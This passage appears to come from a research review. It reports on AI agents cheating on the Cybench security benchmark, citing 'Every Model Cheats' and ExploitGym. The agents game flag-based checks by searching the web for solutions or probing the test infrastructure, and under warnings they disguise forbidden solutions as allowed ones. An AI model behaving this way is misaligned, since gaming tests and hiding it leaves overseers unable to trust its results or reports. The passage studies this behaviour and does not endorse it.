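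*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger set of 22 models, each of which attempted 23 tasks from the Cybench security benchmark under three prompts. As in ExploitGym, agents pass by finding a flag, which a program can check, but here the researchers also audited every transcript for cheating. With no warning against cheating, agents passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

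Even with the warning, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than they did without it. Each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so a single run changes its rate by over four percentage points, and some of those four increases may be due to chance. The kind of cheating also changed, from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating. One found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), compared with 37.1% of passes in the new study. The full paper, *Every Model Cheats*, tests more models and uses a broader definition of cheating. The definition includes failed attempts, probing of the infrastructure, and any web search that names the challenge, even if the agent doesn't then download a solution.

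A warning can also give an agent a reason to hide its cheating. The ExploitGym agents had clear instructions to use only the intended vulnerability and a warning that anything else would fail. They discussed this rule at length and put much of their effort into making a forbidden solution look like an allowed one.
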